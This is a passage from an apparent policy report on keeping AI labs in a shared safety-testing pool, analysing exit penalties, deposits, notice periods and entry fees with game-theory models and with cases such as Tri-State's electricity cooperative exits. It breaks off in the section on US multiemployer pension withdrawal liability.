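Okada points out that, in this example, the full group is stable only when cooperation is worth very little. For six labs with a cost of 10, b would have to be between 1.67 and 2, and each lab would gain at most 2 from full cooperation. Some real treaties have many members and work well, which differs from the model's result. Treaty economists call this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements".

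The last column of the table shows that a lab in the full group stays if it expects others to follow it out, because leaving would give it 12 instead of 14. Groups of three and six are then stable, but groups of four and five are not. *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2005) finds more generally that both large and small groups can be stable when players look ahead. The danger of a chain of exits can therefore keep a pool like this together, provided that all its members foresee it.

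An exit penalty above 6 would also stop any of the six labs from leaving, but it would not get them to join in the first place, as in Grabisch and colleagues' climate model. If three labs already test, a fourth gets 12 by staying out and 6 by joining. If it joined, each of the three members would gain 4, or 12 in total. They could pay it 6 to cover its loss and still gain 6 between them. When outsiders benefit this much from the pool, the entry fee should be negative, meaning that members pay new labs to join.

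### Whether talks can restart

Kováč and Schmidt show that large treaties can form if countries can negotiate again after a failure. In the lab example, suppose five labs are ready to sign and the sixth holds out. If they sign now, each of them gets 10 a year for good. If they wait for one round and the sixth then joins, each gets nothing in the meantime and 14 a year afterwards. They prefer to wait if δ, the value today of a dollar in the next round, is more than 10/14, or about 0.71. The sixth lab cannot then free-ride by staying out, because its absence only delays the agreement. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the five labs prefer to wait when rounds are up to three years apart, but not when they are four years apart.

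A pool could use this result by opening only when all six labs have signed. But the same condition allows stable groups of three, four or five, and the outcome depends on what the labs expect of one another. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that small changes in how they model short-term agreements can change the results considerably. They also treat a signed agreement as binding.

Okada reaches a stronger result with a similar assumption. Members can pay outsiders to join, and nobody who has joined can leave. If countries are patient enough, the full group can then form in the first round. Even impatient countries form the full group after a limited number of rounds, as long as every enlargement raises the total payoff of old and new members. The ban on leaving amounts to an unlimited exit penalty, so a designer cannot use the result to work out how large a realistic penalty should be.

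Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, drop the assumption that commitments are binding. At the start of each period, any member can dissolve the agreement and reopen talks, which may produce a small or large agreement. Members of a small agreement dissolve it in the hope of a better one. Members of a large agreement keep it if they doubt that the next round would go as well. Good agreements therefore form and last only when expectations are moderate. Countries that are too confident abandon good agreements because they expect to benefit from the next one without joining it, while countries with too little hope settle for poor ones.

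In Karp and Sakamoto's model, several weak agreements may form and dissolve before a strong one lasts. This is an argument against heavy exit penalties in a pool's early years, because a penalty that kept three labs in a weak pool could prevent them from replacing it with a better pool of six.

### Restraint between competing AI developers

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI developers directly. They ask when two competing firms would limit the pace of development without a government to make them. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between the two. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit is

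exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability)

where α is larger than β and both are positive. Each firm therefore earns more if it advances and less if its rival does, but both earn more if they advance together.

The main result depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant risk of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. The table covers strategies that respond only to the current state of capabilities and safety.

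| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is stable, and two equal firms cannot stay level with safety for good |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and restraint are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint is stable, and racing in all circumstances is not |

In one of the paper's examples, g is ½, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Two equal firms that start level with safety each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both hold back, and about 0.345 if they race. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

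In this middle range, a lab's outside option depends on what it expects its rival to do, so it can change even if nothing else about either company does. Each firm can support restraint by threatening to race for ever if the other breaks away. The threat is believable only at moderate risk, because a firm would not want to carry it out if the risk were very high.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide a new model until they release it, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider. For risks in the middle range, restraint can last only if rivals find out soon enough. With the same α, β, g and discount rate (3), and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, their formula gives a maximum delay before discovery of about 0.61 units of time. A firm that raced secretly for that long would build a lead of about 0.3 units of capability, which is what a firm racing openly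 would add in 0.3 units of time.

A testing pool could shorten the delay because it would have access to models before their release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside the labs, such as METR's, could play this role. The pool would then be worth more than the money it saves. A lab that left would lose more than the exit penalty, because the other labs could no longer see its progress and might speed up in response.

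The model leaves out several things that matter for a pool. It has only two firms, so it does not cover a third that ignores the agreement. In it, better testing cannot speed up safety progress, though the paper finds that faster progress makes restraint easier to sustain. The model also assumes the firms agree on the risk. A lab whose managers thought a disaster very unlikely would behave as if it were in the first row of the table, where restraint cannot last. Its outside option would include the full profit from racing, and only a payment or an outside authority could keep it in the pool.

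### What models of uncertain investment can guarantee

The simplest way to handle change over time in cooperative game theory is to calculate the core from average values. If a test threatens C's launch in one year out of ten, C's average outside option of 15.8 is below its share, so C would sign a ten-year contract. But C may still want to leave in the year when a test threatens its launch.

A *sequential core* sets a stricter condition, which is that no group could do better by leaving at any later date, whatever has happened by then. The full pool fails this condition in the bad year, because C would need at least 68 and the other members can give it no more than 40. If C's outside option rose only to 30, the contract could satisfy the condition by raising C's share to 30 that year. To write such a contract, the members must list in advance every situation that could arise and estimate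 what each group would be worth in it, and they are most likely to miss the sudden changes that cause the most trouble.

Other versions need less information but give weaker guarantees. Sakr and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a 2009 model by Dario Bauso and Judith Timmer in which values change within known limits and the aim is to keep the full group stable in the long run. Long-run stability is of little use to a pool when a member wants to launch next week, and the limits are hard to know when estimates of what a month's delay costs range from $37 million to $1.7 billion.

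Sakr and colleagues also describe a 2013 model by Ehud Lehrer and Marco Scarsini in which players who split off do not merge again. A similar rule would discourage a lab from leaving over a brief crisis. C gains 28 by leaving in the bad year, after it has paid the penalty. If it then had to stay out for five more years, with an outside option of 10 instead of a share of 15.83, it would lose about 29. (Its models would also go without shared testing for all that time, which is a poor result for a safety scheme.)

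*Real-options* models look at the decision to build. An investor who can wait has something like a financial option: it may invest later but does not have to, and waiting brings information. In the standard version with no expected growth, the investor should wait until the benefits are worth m times the cost:

m = β / (β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate, σ measures how much the benefits vary from year to year, and β is unrelated to the β in Fudenberg and Koh's model. At a discount rate of 10%, m is 1.25 if σ is 10% and about 2.9 if σ is 50%. A facility that costs 100 to build would therefore need expected benefits worth 125 in a calm market and about 290 in a volatile one. Labs that are slow to commit to a shared facility may simply be waiting for better information.

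*Dynamic stability of cooperative investment under uncertainty* (2025) combines this approach with cooperative game theory. In its model, each investor can break off talks with one group and form another. A proportional scheme produces the highest total value and the earliest investment, probably because when each lab's share of the cost equals its share of the benefits, all the labs have the same ratio of benefit to cost and want to build at the same time. The Shapley dues in the main example are close to proportional, with lab A paying 62.5% of its benefit, lab B 61.7% and lab C 60.4%.

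The paper proves that the proportional scheme is stable if every member gains from synergy with the group. It can be stable even when some members do not gain, if market growth and uncertainty are both low or both high. Groups are more likely to break up when one is high and the other is low. An earlier version, *Dynamic Stability of Cooperative Investment under Uncertainty* (2023), found that the same conditions apply to projects with a single leader, which most closely resemble a testing pool with a host.

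On that basis, late 2026 may not be a bad time to form a pool, since the AI market is growing rapidly and is highly uncertain. But a designer would need estimates of future growth and volatility. These models also offer less guidance on a lab that leaves after the facility is built, because the outside option in them is to join a different group before investing.

*Investment, uncertainty, and production games* (2009) finds that joint investment under uncertainty is quite manageable to analyse when there are no economies of scale, but a secure facility does not meet that condition, because sharing a fixed cost among several labs is an economy of scale. The paper also finds that a project deserves a bonus if it pays off when others do not, because it steadies the group's total return. This result may be more useful, since by the same logic a pool could charge lower dues to a lab that needs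 testing time when the others do not.

*Exit-and-Join Dynamics and Equilibrium in Continuum Cooperative Games* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to the problem of exit charges by including the cost of switching groups and rules on whom a group will accept. Under certain conditions, membership stabilizes from any starting point. However, Zhu assumes so many players that each is too small for its departure to matter, which is not true of any lab in a pool of six frontier labs.

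## Holding members more firmly with deposits, notice periods and late-entry fees

A make-whole penalty repays the members who stay, but it may not keep a lab in the pool. In the main example (figures for the invented pools are in millions of dollars a year), lab C's outside option is worth 45. After paying a penalty of 24.17 to leave, C keeps 20.83, which is 5 more than the 15.83 share it would get by staying. Only a penalty above 29.17 would keep it in.

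### When a penalty should do more than compensate

If nobody outside the pool is affected, C should leave, because the players have a total of 95 if it leaves and 90 if it stays.

Harm to the public can justify a higher exit penalty. Suppose C's membership is worth 20 a year to people outside the pool, because shared testing makes a dangerous release less likely. The total value to everyone is then 110 if C stays and 95 if it leaves. Adding the 20 to the make-whole penalty raises it to 44.17. C stays, because leaving would bring it only 0.83 after the penalty. It would now leave only for an outside option worth more than 60, which is the full value of its membership (40 to the pool and 20 to the public).

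Nobody can measure the public benefit of 20 precisely. If C's outside option is 45, a rough estimate is enough, because C should stay as long as the public benefit is more than 5. But the contract has to set the penalty before anyone knows C's outside option, and every error of 1 in the estimate moves C's threshold for leaving by 1.

The other members should not receive the extra 20. If they did, they would be 20 better off after C left, and they might try to drive it out, for example by giving it the worst testing slots. They would also settle for less. With an outside option of 45, C could offer them 26 to let it leave. C would keep 19, which is more than its share, and the others would get more than the 24.17 they lose, so both sides would gain at the public's expense.

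The right to the extra 20 should therefore belong to someone outside the pool, such as a public fund that pays for independent tests of C's models. The members could still waive their own compensation, but C could no longer leave cheaply, because it would owe the fund 20 and the others would want at least 24.17.

A government could instead pay C 20 for each year it stays. Leaving would then cost C the 24.17 penalty and the 20 subsidy, so the incentive to stay would be the same. The subsidy would also attract labs to the pool, whereas a penalty may put them off. But the public would pay every year, including years when C had no wish to leave.

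### How exit terms affect the decision to join

A lab that expects better opportunities later will look at the exit terms before it joins. Suppose C's outside option is worth 10 this year. Next year it will be worth 10 with probability 0.7, or 45 with probability 0.3. The pool runs for two years, with or without C.

| C's choice | Year 1 | Year 2, if the option is 10 | Year 2, if the option is 45 | Expected total |
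|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join, with a make-whole penalty | 15.83 | 15.83 | 20.83 | 33.17 |
| Join, locked in | 15.83 | 15.83 | 15.83 | 31.67 |
| Stay out for good | 10 | 10 | 45 | 30.5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 10 | 15.83 | 45 | 34.58 |

The second row also applies to the penalty of 44.17, because C would stay in either case. Under both sets of exit terms, C does better by joining than by staying out for good, but better still by waiting. C gains only 1.42 by waiting instead of joining with a make-whole penalty, while the other members lose an expected 31.42 over the two years, because they go without C's dues in the first year and get no compensation if C never joins.

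A late-entry fee can remove the reward for waiting. If C waits, it has a 0.7 chance of joining in the second year and paying the fee. To offset the 1.42 gain from waiting, the fee must therefore be at least 1.42/0.7, or about 2.0. If the exit terms lock C in, waiting is worth 2.92 more than joining, and the fee must be about 4.2. A firmer exit charge therefore requires a higher late-entry fee.

A late-entry fee above 5.83 would keep C out altogether, because that is all C gains by joining in the second year. This limits the fee's effect when good alternatives are common. If the chance of the 45 were above one in three, C would rather stay out for good than be locked in, whatever the late-entry fee. With a make-whole penalty, this threshold is about 39%. Above these thresholds, the members would have to pay C to join, which they could afford because its dues are worth 24.17 a year to them.

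Laboratory evidence also suggests that rules on leaving need to be combined with rules on joining. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, an experiment in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, let people avoid contributing to a common good by staying out of an agreement or by breaking it after joining. Penalties for breaking the agreement significantly improved compliance when there were also penalties for staying out, but did not improve it on their own.

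### Deposits paid in advance

A penalty has to be collected from a lab that has already left. A deposit avoids this problem because a neutral party already holds the money. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, designed a simple version for climate treaties, which appeared in a journal in 2009 as *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*. It has two stages:

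1. Each player decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution.
2. If everyone has paid, each player who then makes the agreed contribution gets its deposit back, and the others forfeit theirs. If anyone has not paid, the institution returns all the deposits and there is no agreement.

A player keeps its promise if

deposit > (a − b) × c

where c is the agreed contribution, a is what each unit of it costs the player, and b is what the player itself gains from each unit.

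In the earlier example of six labs, strict testing costs a lab 10 and gives every lab a benefit of 4, so a deposit of just over 6 is enough to stop a lab from skipping its tests.

Unlike an exit penalty, the refund rule also gives labs a reason to join. A lab outside a group of five would get 20, more than the 14 it gets as a member of the full group. But if one lab refuses to pay the deposit, the agreement collapses and that lab gets nothing, so each lab does better by paying if the others pay. If two labs refuse, neither can rescue the agreement by paying on its own. Gerber and Wichardt show that if the institution keeps a small fee from each deposit, the only stable outcomes are that all labs pay or none do.

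The mechanism also depends on the collapse being final. After getting their deposits back, five labs could sign a new agreement without the sixth and earn 10 each, and the sixth would again get 20. If the sixth lab expected this, it would have no reason to pay the deposit. But a strict rule that everyone must join would let any one lab block the pool.

A deposit must be at least as large as what a member would gain by leaving, which could be much more than 6. When a bad test result threatened to delay C's launch by a month at a cost of 58, keeping C in took a penalty of at least 52.17. Anthropic could easily put up that much, which is less than 1% of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a month's delay cost $1.7 billion, the high estimate, the deposit would be a serious burden.

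### When labs should pay their deposits

In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) study agreements in which players build up a deposit over time. In each period, the players act, see what the others did and then decide whether to pay in. Those who keep to the agreement get their money back at the end. The researchers prove that deposits can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it would get in its worst single-period equilibrium, provided players are patient enough and the agreement runs long enough.

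Without deposits, an agreement with a known end date can fail from the first year. In the last year of a five-year agreement, the six labs have no future cooperation to lose, so each skips its tests. Since they all expect this, they have no reason to test in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

A deposit stops the unravelling if it covers the temptation in the last year, which is 6. In the earlier years, each lab tests because it expects the others to stop for good if it does not. Each lab therefore needs to deposit only 6, and can wait until the end of the fourth year to do so. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, tying up the money for the final year costs a lab 0.44 in first-year terms, compared with 2.06 if it pays the deposit in the first year.

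Late payment is cheaper, but it means the pool holds no money if a lab receives an unexpected offer in the second year. Salizzoni and colleagues recommend early deposits when early withdrawal is the main danger, as in international agreements. Their advice also suits AI labs, whose outside options can change within weeks.

The threat to stop all testing is also a poor basis for a safety scheme. Salizzoni and colleagues consider a milder response, in which some players keep cooperating after another breaks the agreement. This does less damage but requires a larger deposit, because the defector still benefits from what the others do. If five labs kept testing after the sixth stopped, the sixth would gain 6 in every remaining year. To prevent this, a deposit paid at the start and returned after five years would have to be about 37.5. A deposit of 30 would be enough if the lab got back 6 at the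 end of each year, because the lab values money more the sooner it receives it.

### What laboratory experiments found

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested a deposit mechanism. It achieved nearly full efficiency when an agreement required every player to join, but was far less effective and sometimes made things worse when only some were required. This is a concern for a testing pool, which may have to start with only three or four labs.

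*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied whether people would set up an organisation that binds its members to contribute. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of four, and each received 20 points per round. Each point given to a common project earned every player in the group 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other. In each round, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to give all their points. The organisation formed only if everyone who was willing then voted for it, and it cost its members 2 points in total.

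| Players willing to join | Organisation formed, return of 0.4 | Organisation formed, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% of 7 cases | 28% of 18 |
| 2 | 3% of 34 | 38% of 40 |
| 3 | 23% of 65 | 37% of 59 |
| 4 | 69% of 114 | 91% of 99 |

With a return of 0.4, members of a three-player organisation would have earned about 23.3 points each, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. Yet players usually refused to form one, apparently because the player who stayed out would have earned 44. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Organisations formed in 43% of rounds at the lower return and 61% at the higher one, and most included all four players. At the lower return, players contributed an average of 10.6 points in groups that could form an organisation and 5.0 in groups that could not.

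The theory of climate treaties predicts that small groups will cooperate while others free-ride. These results suggest instead that people may prefer no agreement to a partial one, which makes the threat in the deposit mechanism more believable. But the participants were playing for about €24 each. A company's directors may find it harder to refuse a profitable agreement just because a competitor would profit more.

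People seem willing to join groups that can punish them. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated an earlier experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a group whose members could reward and fine one another and one whose members could not. By the last round, the share choosing the group with rewards and fines ranged from 64% to 97% across the laboratories. The original findings held up fully in five of the seven. But participants could switch groups every round, so the experiment does not show that they would accept a penalty for leaving.

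Even small charges may help. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that deposits too small to deter a self-interested player still helped groups cooperate, perhaps because paying one signalled that a player intended to keep its promise. The agreements also worked well when the benefits were uncertain. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* also found that fines raised cooperation even when they were too small to make cooperating a self-interested player's best choice. But a company with a billion-dollar launch at stake is less likely to respond to a small charge.

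Someone must also pay to check that members comply. McEvoy (2008) found that when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves, the group provided less of the common good. Some members cheated, and the cost of enforcement raised the number of members an agreement needed to be worthwhile. A pool could pay for checks with the interest on its deposits, though its members would then lose that income.

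### Rewarding labs that join early

A pool can discourage waiting by charging a late-entry fee or by dividing its value so that nobody gains from joining later. In *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied groups such as start-ups, where people join one at a time and the group must permanently divide its value after each arrival. They looked for a rule under which nobody's share falls when others join, nobody gains by arriving later, and each person's share, averaged over all orders of arrival, equals their Shapley value.

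The main pool can have all three if its members recalculate the Shapley value each time a lab joins, because the game is convex.

The properties can conflict when labs are substitutes. Suppose a host needs one lab to run its facility and a second lab adds nothing. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that gives the whole value to the first indispensable player to arrive, meaning the first one the group needs to create that value. If lab A arrives first and the host second, both are indispensable and lab A gets everything. But if the host waits until lab B has also arrived, neither lab is indispensable and the host gets everything. They prove that no rule has all three properties in a game like this.

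Giving everything to one player is also hard to defend as fair. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao) spreads the reward among the indispensable players, so three players who are all needed can get a third each. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) argues against the original rule because it may give nothing to a newcomer whose arrival creates the value. Its own rules drop the link to the Shapley value, give such a newcomer a share immediately, and also reward earlier members who helped create the new value. These rules may suit a pool still trying to persuade labs to join.

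None of these rules replaces the late-entry fee in the two-year example, because the models assume that a player waits only to get a larger share. But C's share is 15.83 whenever it joins, and it waits to see next year's outside option before committing.

### When exit charges shut out a better pool

A lab that leaves may want to join another testing pool, and a high exit penalty can keep that pool from competing. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry*, a 1987 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, describes this problem. In a version of their example, a customer values a product at 100 and the existing supplier can make it for 50. A rival may appear later, with a cost equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Without a long-term contract, the rival wins the customer whenever its cost is below 50.

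Suppose the customer agrees to buy from the existing supplier at 75, or to pay it 50 to switch. The rival has to charge 25 or less to win the customer, so it enters only if its cost is below 25. The supplier's expected profit rises from 25 to 31.25, and the customer is no worse off on average. Both have reason to sign, although the contract shuts out the rival in half of the cases where its cost is lower than the supplier's.

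In the main pool, a make-whole penalty lets C move to a rival that offers it more than the 40 it adds to its present pool. With a penalty of 44.17, the rival would have to offer more than 60. That threshold is too high if the rival tests C's models just as strictly, because the public loses nothing when C moves. The contract should therefore charge the extra 20 only to a lab that gives up shared testing or moves to a weaker scheme.

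### Notice periods, staged refunds and access to test material

The members can also make leaving slower, or less attractive, without a larger penalty.

| Term | What C loses by leaving | What the others get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice | Half of its first-year gain | C's dues for six months | Does little against a lasting alternative |
| Deposit with staged refunds | The part not yet returned | The forfeited money, if the contract says so | Ties up cash |
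| Loss of test material | Whatever the material is worth to it | Nothing directly | Weaker testing outside the pool |

With an outside option of 45, six months' notice would cut C's first-year gain from leaving from 29.17 to 14.58. The others would lose 12.08 instead of 24.17 and would have time to find another member or reduce their costs. C would still leave if the outside option lasted.

A notice period is more useful after a bad test result. In the earlier example, C could avoid a month's delay by leaving at once, which raised its outside option from 10 to 68. If the pool's rules still applied to C during a month's notice, it would have to delay the launch anyway, so its outside option would return to 10 and it would stay. The notice period would only need to be at least as long as the longest delay the pool can order, so members could set it without knowing whether a month's delay costs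 $37 million or $1.7 billion.

C could still break the contract and launch during the notice period. The notice requirement therefore works only if an open breach would leave C worse off than a lawful exit, through a forfeited deposit, a court order or lost customers. A lab might also give notice before every important test as a precaution. To prevent this, the contract could forbid labs from withdrawing a notice and apply the pool's decisions to every model a lab submitted before it left.

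Refunding a deposit in stages keeps it in line with the losses a member's departure would cause the others. If C joined for five years, leaving early would cost the other members 24.17 for each year left. A deposit of 120.83, refunded in five equal yearly parts, would always match their remaining loss. But at an interest rate of 10%, tying up this money would cost C about 36 over the five years, nearly half of the 79 it earns from the pool. Paying C interest on the deposit, or accepting a bank guarantee instead, would reduce that cost.

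Such a deposit holds labs most tightly at the beginning, but Karp and Sakamoto's model suggests that this is when members may need to replace a weak pool with a better one. The contract could return all the deposits if a large majority voted to make the change. A lab that left alone would still forfeit its deposit.

Loss of access to test material is the easiest of these terms to apply, because the host can close the lab's account. It could also change a lab's decision when the choice is close. With a make-whole penalty, C is only 5 better off outside the pool, so it would stay if the material were worth more than 5 to it. However, a lab that has already copied the tests loses only the updates, and the remaining members may have to replace tests that an outsider has seen.

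Cutting off access also destroys value, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If C left anyway, it would test its models less well, and the public would bear part of the risk. The pool could withhold new test sets, since a former member might train its models to pass them, but still send C urgent warnings about dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards.

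## What happened where members had to pay to leave

Electricity cooperatives, pension plans and research consortia have had to deal with departing members for decades. The four cases below are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often exit charges work. They also differ from a testing pool in important ways:

| | Members | What they share | How fast members' alternatives change | Who can set the terms from outside |
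|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-State (electricity) | 39 utilities in mid-2026 | Power stations and lines that last for decades | Over years | A federal regulator |
| US multiemployer pension plans | From a handful of employers to thousands | Pension promises that last for decades | Over years | Congress and a federal insurer |
| ITER (nuclear fusion) | Seven | One reactor, planned over decades | Very slowly | Nobody |
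| SEMATECH (computer chips) | 14 companies at first | A research plant and new equipment | Within a few years | Nobody, though the government paid up to half |
| Testing pool | Perhaps six labs | A secure building, plus computers and tests that date quickly | Within weeks | Nobody yet |

### Tri-State's dispute over the price of leaving

Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association is a not-for-profit cooperative owned by the local utilities it supplies with electricity in Colorado, Nebraska, New Mexico and Wyoming. The utilities signed contracts to buy almost all their power from it until 2050. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in *Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026), this assured income helped Tri-State borrow money for power stations and lines. The contracts did not mention early exit. The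 bylaws allowed it on "equitable terms and conditions" chosen by the board, but gave no formula for setting them.

The first two members to leave negotiated their own terms. Kit Carson Electric Cooperative paid $37 million in 2016, and Delta-Montrose Electric Association agreed to pay $136.5 million in 2020, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Co-ops in Wyoming and Beyond Look to United Power as Template* (2024). S&P Global reported that a rival supplier advanced nearly $100 million of the two fees. An exit fee is a weaker barrier when a competitor will lend the money to pay it. A cloud company that wanted a lab's business could similarly offer to advance the lab's fee for leaving a testing pool.

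United Power, the largest member, provided about 20% of Tri-State's revenue. It complained of high prices and too much fossil fuel, according to pv magazine's *To access low-cost renewables, a Colorado co-op plans to exit Tri-State utility* (2021). When United Power first sought to leave, it calculated that a fair exit fee would be $150 million to $200 million. Tri-State's figure was $1.6 billion, The Colorado Sun reported. La Plata Electric Association received an estimate of $449 million. A critic quoted by The Durango Herald called these figures "bloated" and said Tri-State used them to keep members from leaving. Tri-State held that a departure should not harm the remaining members' finances.

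The two sides also fought over who should decide. United Power and La Plata took the dispute to Colorado's utility regulator. A few months earlier, however, Tri-State had admitted its first member that was not a utility, which ended its exemption from federal regulation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took over the case and considered three main formulas:

| Proposed by | What a leaver would pay | Result |
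|---|---|---|
| Tri-State | The revenue expected from it until 2050, less what Tri-State could earn by reselling its power and less the value of its equity; or its share of debt, if higher | Rejected |
| United Power | A share of the debt and contracts for generating power, in proportion to its equity, and nothing for power lines | Rejected |
| FERC's staff | A share of all debt and long-term obligations, in proportion to its last three years of bills | Adopted in December 2023, with changes |

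Tri-State's formula resembles a make-whole penalty calculated over the rest of the contract. A FERC judge found that it would bring in $9.1 billion if every member left, almost double Tri-State's total liabilities. FERC objected that Tri-State would collect decades of revenue from members it no longer had to serve, and that the charge would improperly deter members from leaving. It also said that a member who gives two years' notice and follows the published terms has not broken its contract, so damages for breach are the wrong measure.

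FERC added that the remaining members have no right to keep the economies of scale that came from the departing member's participation. This is a problem for the make-whole penalty in the main invented pool, which compensates the remaining labs for that loss. Suppose lab C leaves with three years to run, while the pool still owes $60 million on its building. If nobody takes C's place, the other labs lose $72.5 million in dues. C pays about 26% of the dues, so a charge based on debt would be $15.7 million, plus its share of any long-term contracts. That would leave the others almost $57 million short unless they could sell C's testing time or cut their costs.

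Tri-State argued that a debt formula charges departing members too little early in a contract and too much near its end. FERC replied that a member should pay for the debts Tri-State took on to serve it, no matter when it leaves, and that the contract gave Tri-State no right to future revenue. In March 2026 the appeals court upheld FERC's decision.

The court did not rule out larger charges elsewhere. In an earlier case, customers of New England Power had to give seven years' notice to end their contracts. The company proposed letting them leave after 30 days if they paid for its lost revenue, and FERC and another appeals court accepted the plan. A testing pool could offer a similar choice between a modest charge with long notice and a larger one for leaving at once. Two years' notice alone would do little for a lab whose alternatives change within weeks.

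### What Tri-State's members paid and what followed

| Member | Left | Exit charge | Cash paid after credit for its equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Power | May 2024 | $709.4 million | $627.2 million |
| Mountain Parks Electric | February 2025 | $86 million | Not published in the annual report |
| La Plata Electric | April 2026 | $208.4 million | $159.3 million |

United Power and La Plata were each charged less than half of Tri-State's early estimates. The charges include a share of the debt on power lines, which a departing member can recover through credits on its monthly bills if it keeps using the lines. In BizWest (2024), United Power's chief executive said its cash payment consisted of an exit fee of roughly $450 million and a prepayment of about $180 million for using the lines. One of the three appeals judges dissented over the credits, concerned that they would raise costs for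 the remaining members, according to The Gazette (2026).

Such a credit has an advantage in a testing pool that it lacks in electricity. If a lab that left could recover part of its exit charge only by testing at the facility, it would have a financial reason to keep doing so. The other members would have to keep capacity available for it, but they would still have it as a customer.

The exit charge delayed one departure. Northwest Rural Public Power District had given notice that it would leave in May 2024, but it did not pay the charge, so it remained a member (Tri-State, 2024). It has since given notice again, to leave in January 2027, at an estimated charge of $20 million.

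Poudre Valley Rural Electric Association gave notice in December 2021, two days after United Power, but is still a member. It provided 12.2% of Tri-State's revenue from member utilities in 2025, according to Tri-State (2026). The exit charge may have influenced its decision to stay, but Tri-State had also made membership less restrictive. Members can now generate up to 20% of their own power, up from 5%, and can propose larger projects of their own that would sell power to Tri-State. A testing pool could likewise keep a dissatisfied lab by letting it run some tests elsewhere to an agreed standard.

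Thirty-two members now have contracts until 2066, 16 years longer than before, although each can leave with two years' notice and a payment. They agreed to the longer term knowing the price of leaving, and knowing it may have made the commitment easier to accept.

Tri-State's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists seven more members that have given notice to leave and that together provided 8.6% of its revenue from member utilities in the first half of 2026. Tri-State had 44 members in 2016, according to Pagosa Daily Post's *Tri-State Electric Association Continues to Lose Members*. If all seven leave, it will have 32.

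The members who stayed seem to have been fairly well protected at first. Tri-State (2025) reported that in 2024 it cut its long-term debt by $173.9 million, repaid all its short-term borrowing and sold more power to non-members. Members paid an average of 7.39 cents per kilowatt-hour that year, almost the same as in 2021.

The average rose to 7.74 cents in 2025, even though Tri-State reported no rate increase that year. An average can rise without one when the mix of members or their pattern of use changes. In the first half of 2026, average rates were 7% higher than a year earlier. Tri-State also used $34.2 million from past exits to support its income in those six months, and ended with a surplus of $0.4 million. Without that money, and with everything else unchanged, it would have needed about 6% more from its members to end with the same surplus.

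Exit payments eventually run out, whereas the members that left would have kept paying their bills until 2050 if they had stayed. Jemez Mountains Electric Cooperative, one of the seven members now planning to leave, named projected rate increases as a driving factor. If earlier exits contributed to those increases, this would be an example of one departure encouraging another. But Tri-State was also preparing its largest ever investment in power plants and lines, so the increases might have happened without those exits.

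The members' alternatives had changed since they signed their contracts. La Plata had extended its contract in 2007 (Tri-State, 2026). On the day it left, it joined the Southwest Power Pool, a regional electricity market that was just expanding into the western grid, and it expected cheaper power there (LPEA, 2026). Leaving does not guarantee lower prices, though. United Power announced an average rate increase of 9.5% before it left, and more increases days before the exit.

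There is little evidence on whether Tri-State's charge deterred new members, since the five departures up to April 2026 account for the whole fall in membership from 44 to 39. The Southwest Power Pool provides better evidence. In 2019 FERC found that the pool's exit fee was a barrier to membership for organisations that did not own transmission lines, and that the fee was not needed to keep the pool solvent or to stop costs from shifting to others. A testing pool could have the same problem if a small developer that only wanted access to test material had to pay for a share of the secure building.

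### Pension plans and debts that newcomers inherit

In the United States, several employers often fund a single pension plan, usually under agreements with a trade union. The Multiemployer Pension Plan Amendments Act of 1980 requires an employer that leaves an underfunded plan to pay *withdrawal liability*. This is the employer's share of the gap between the plan's assets and the benefits workers have earned a right to.

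The law allows several ways to calculate the share. One common method uses contributions over the previous five years:

withdrawal liability = plan's shortfall × employer's contributions ÷ all employers' contributions

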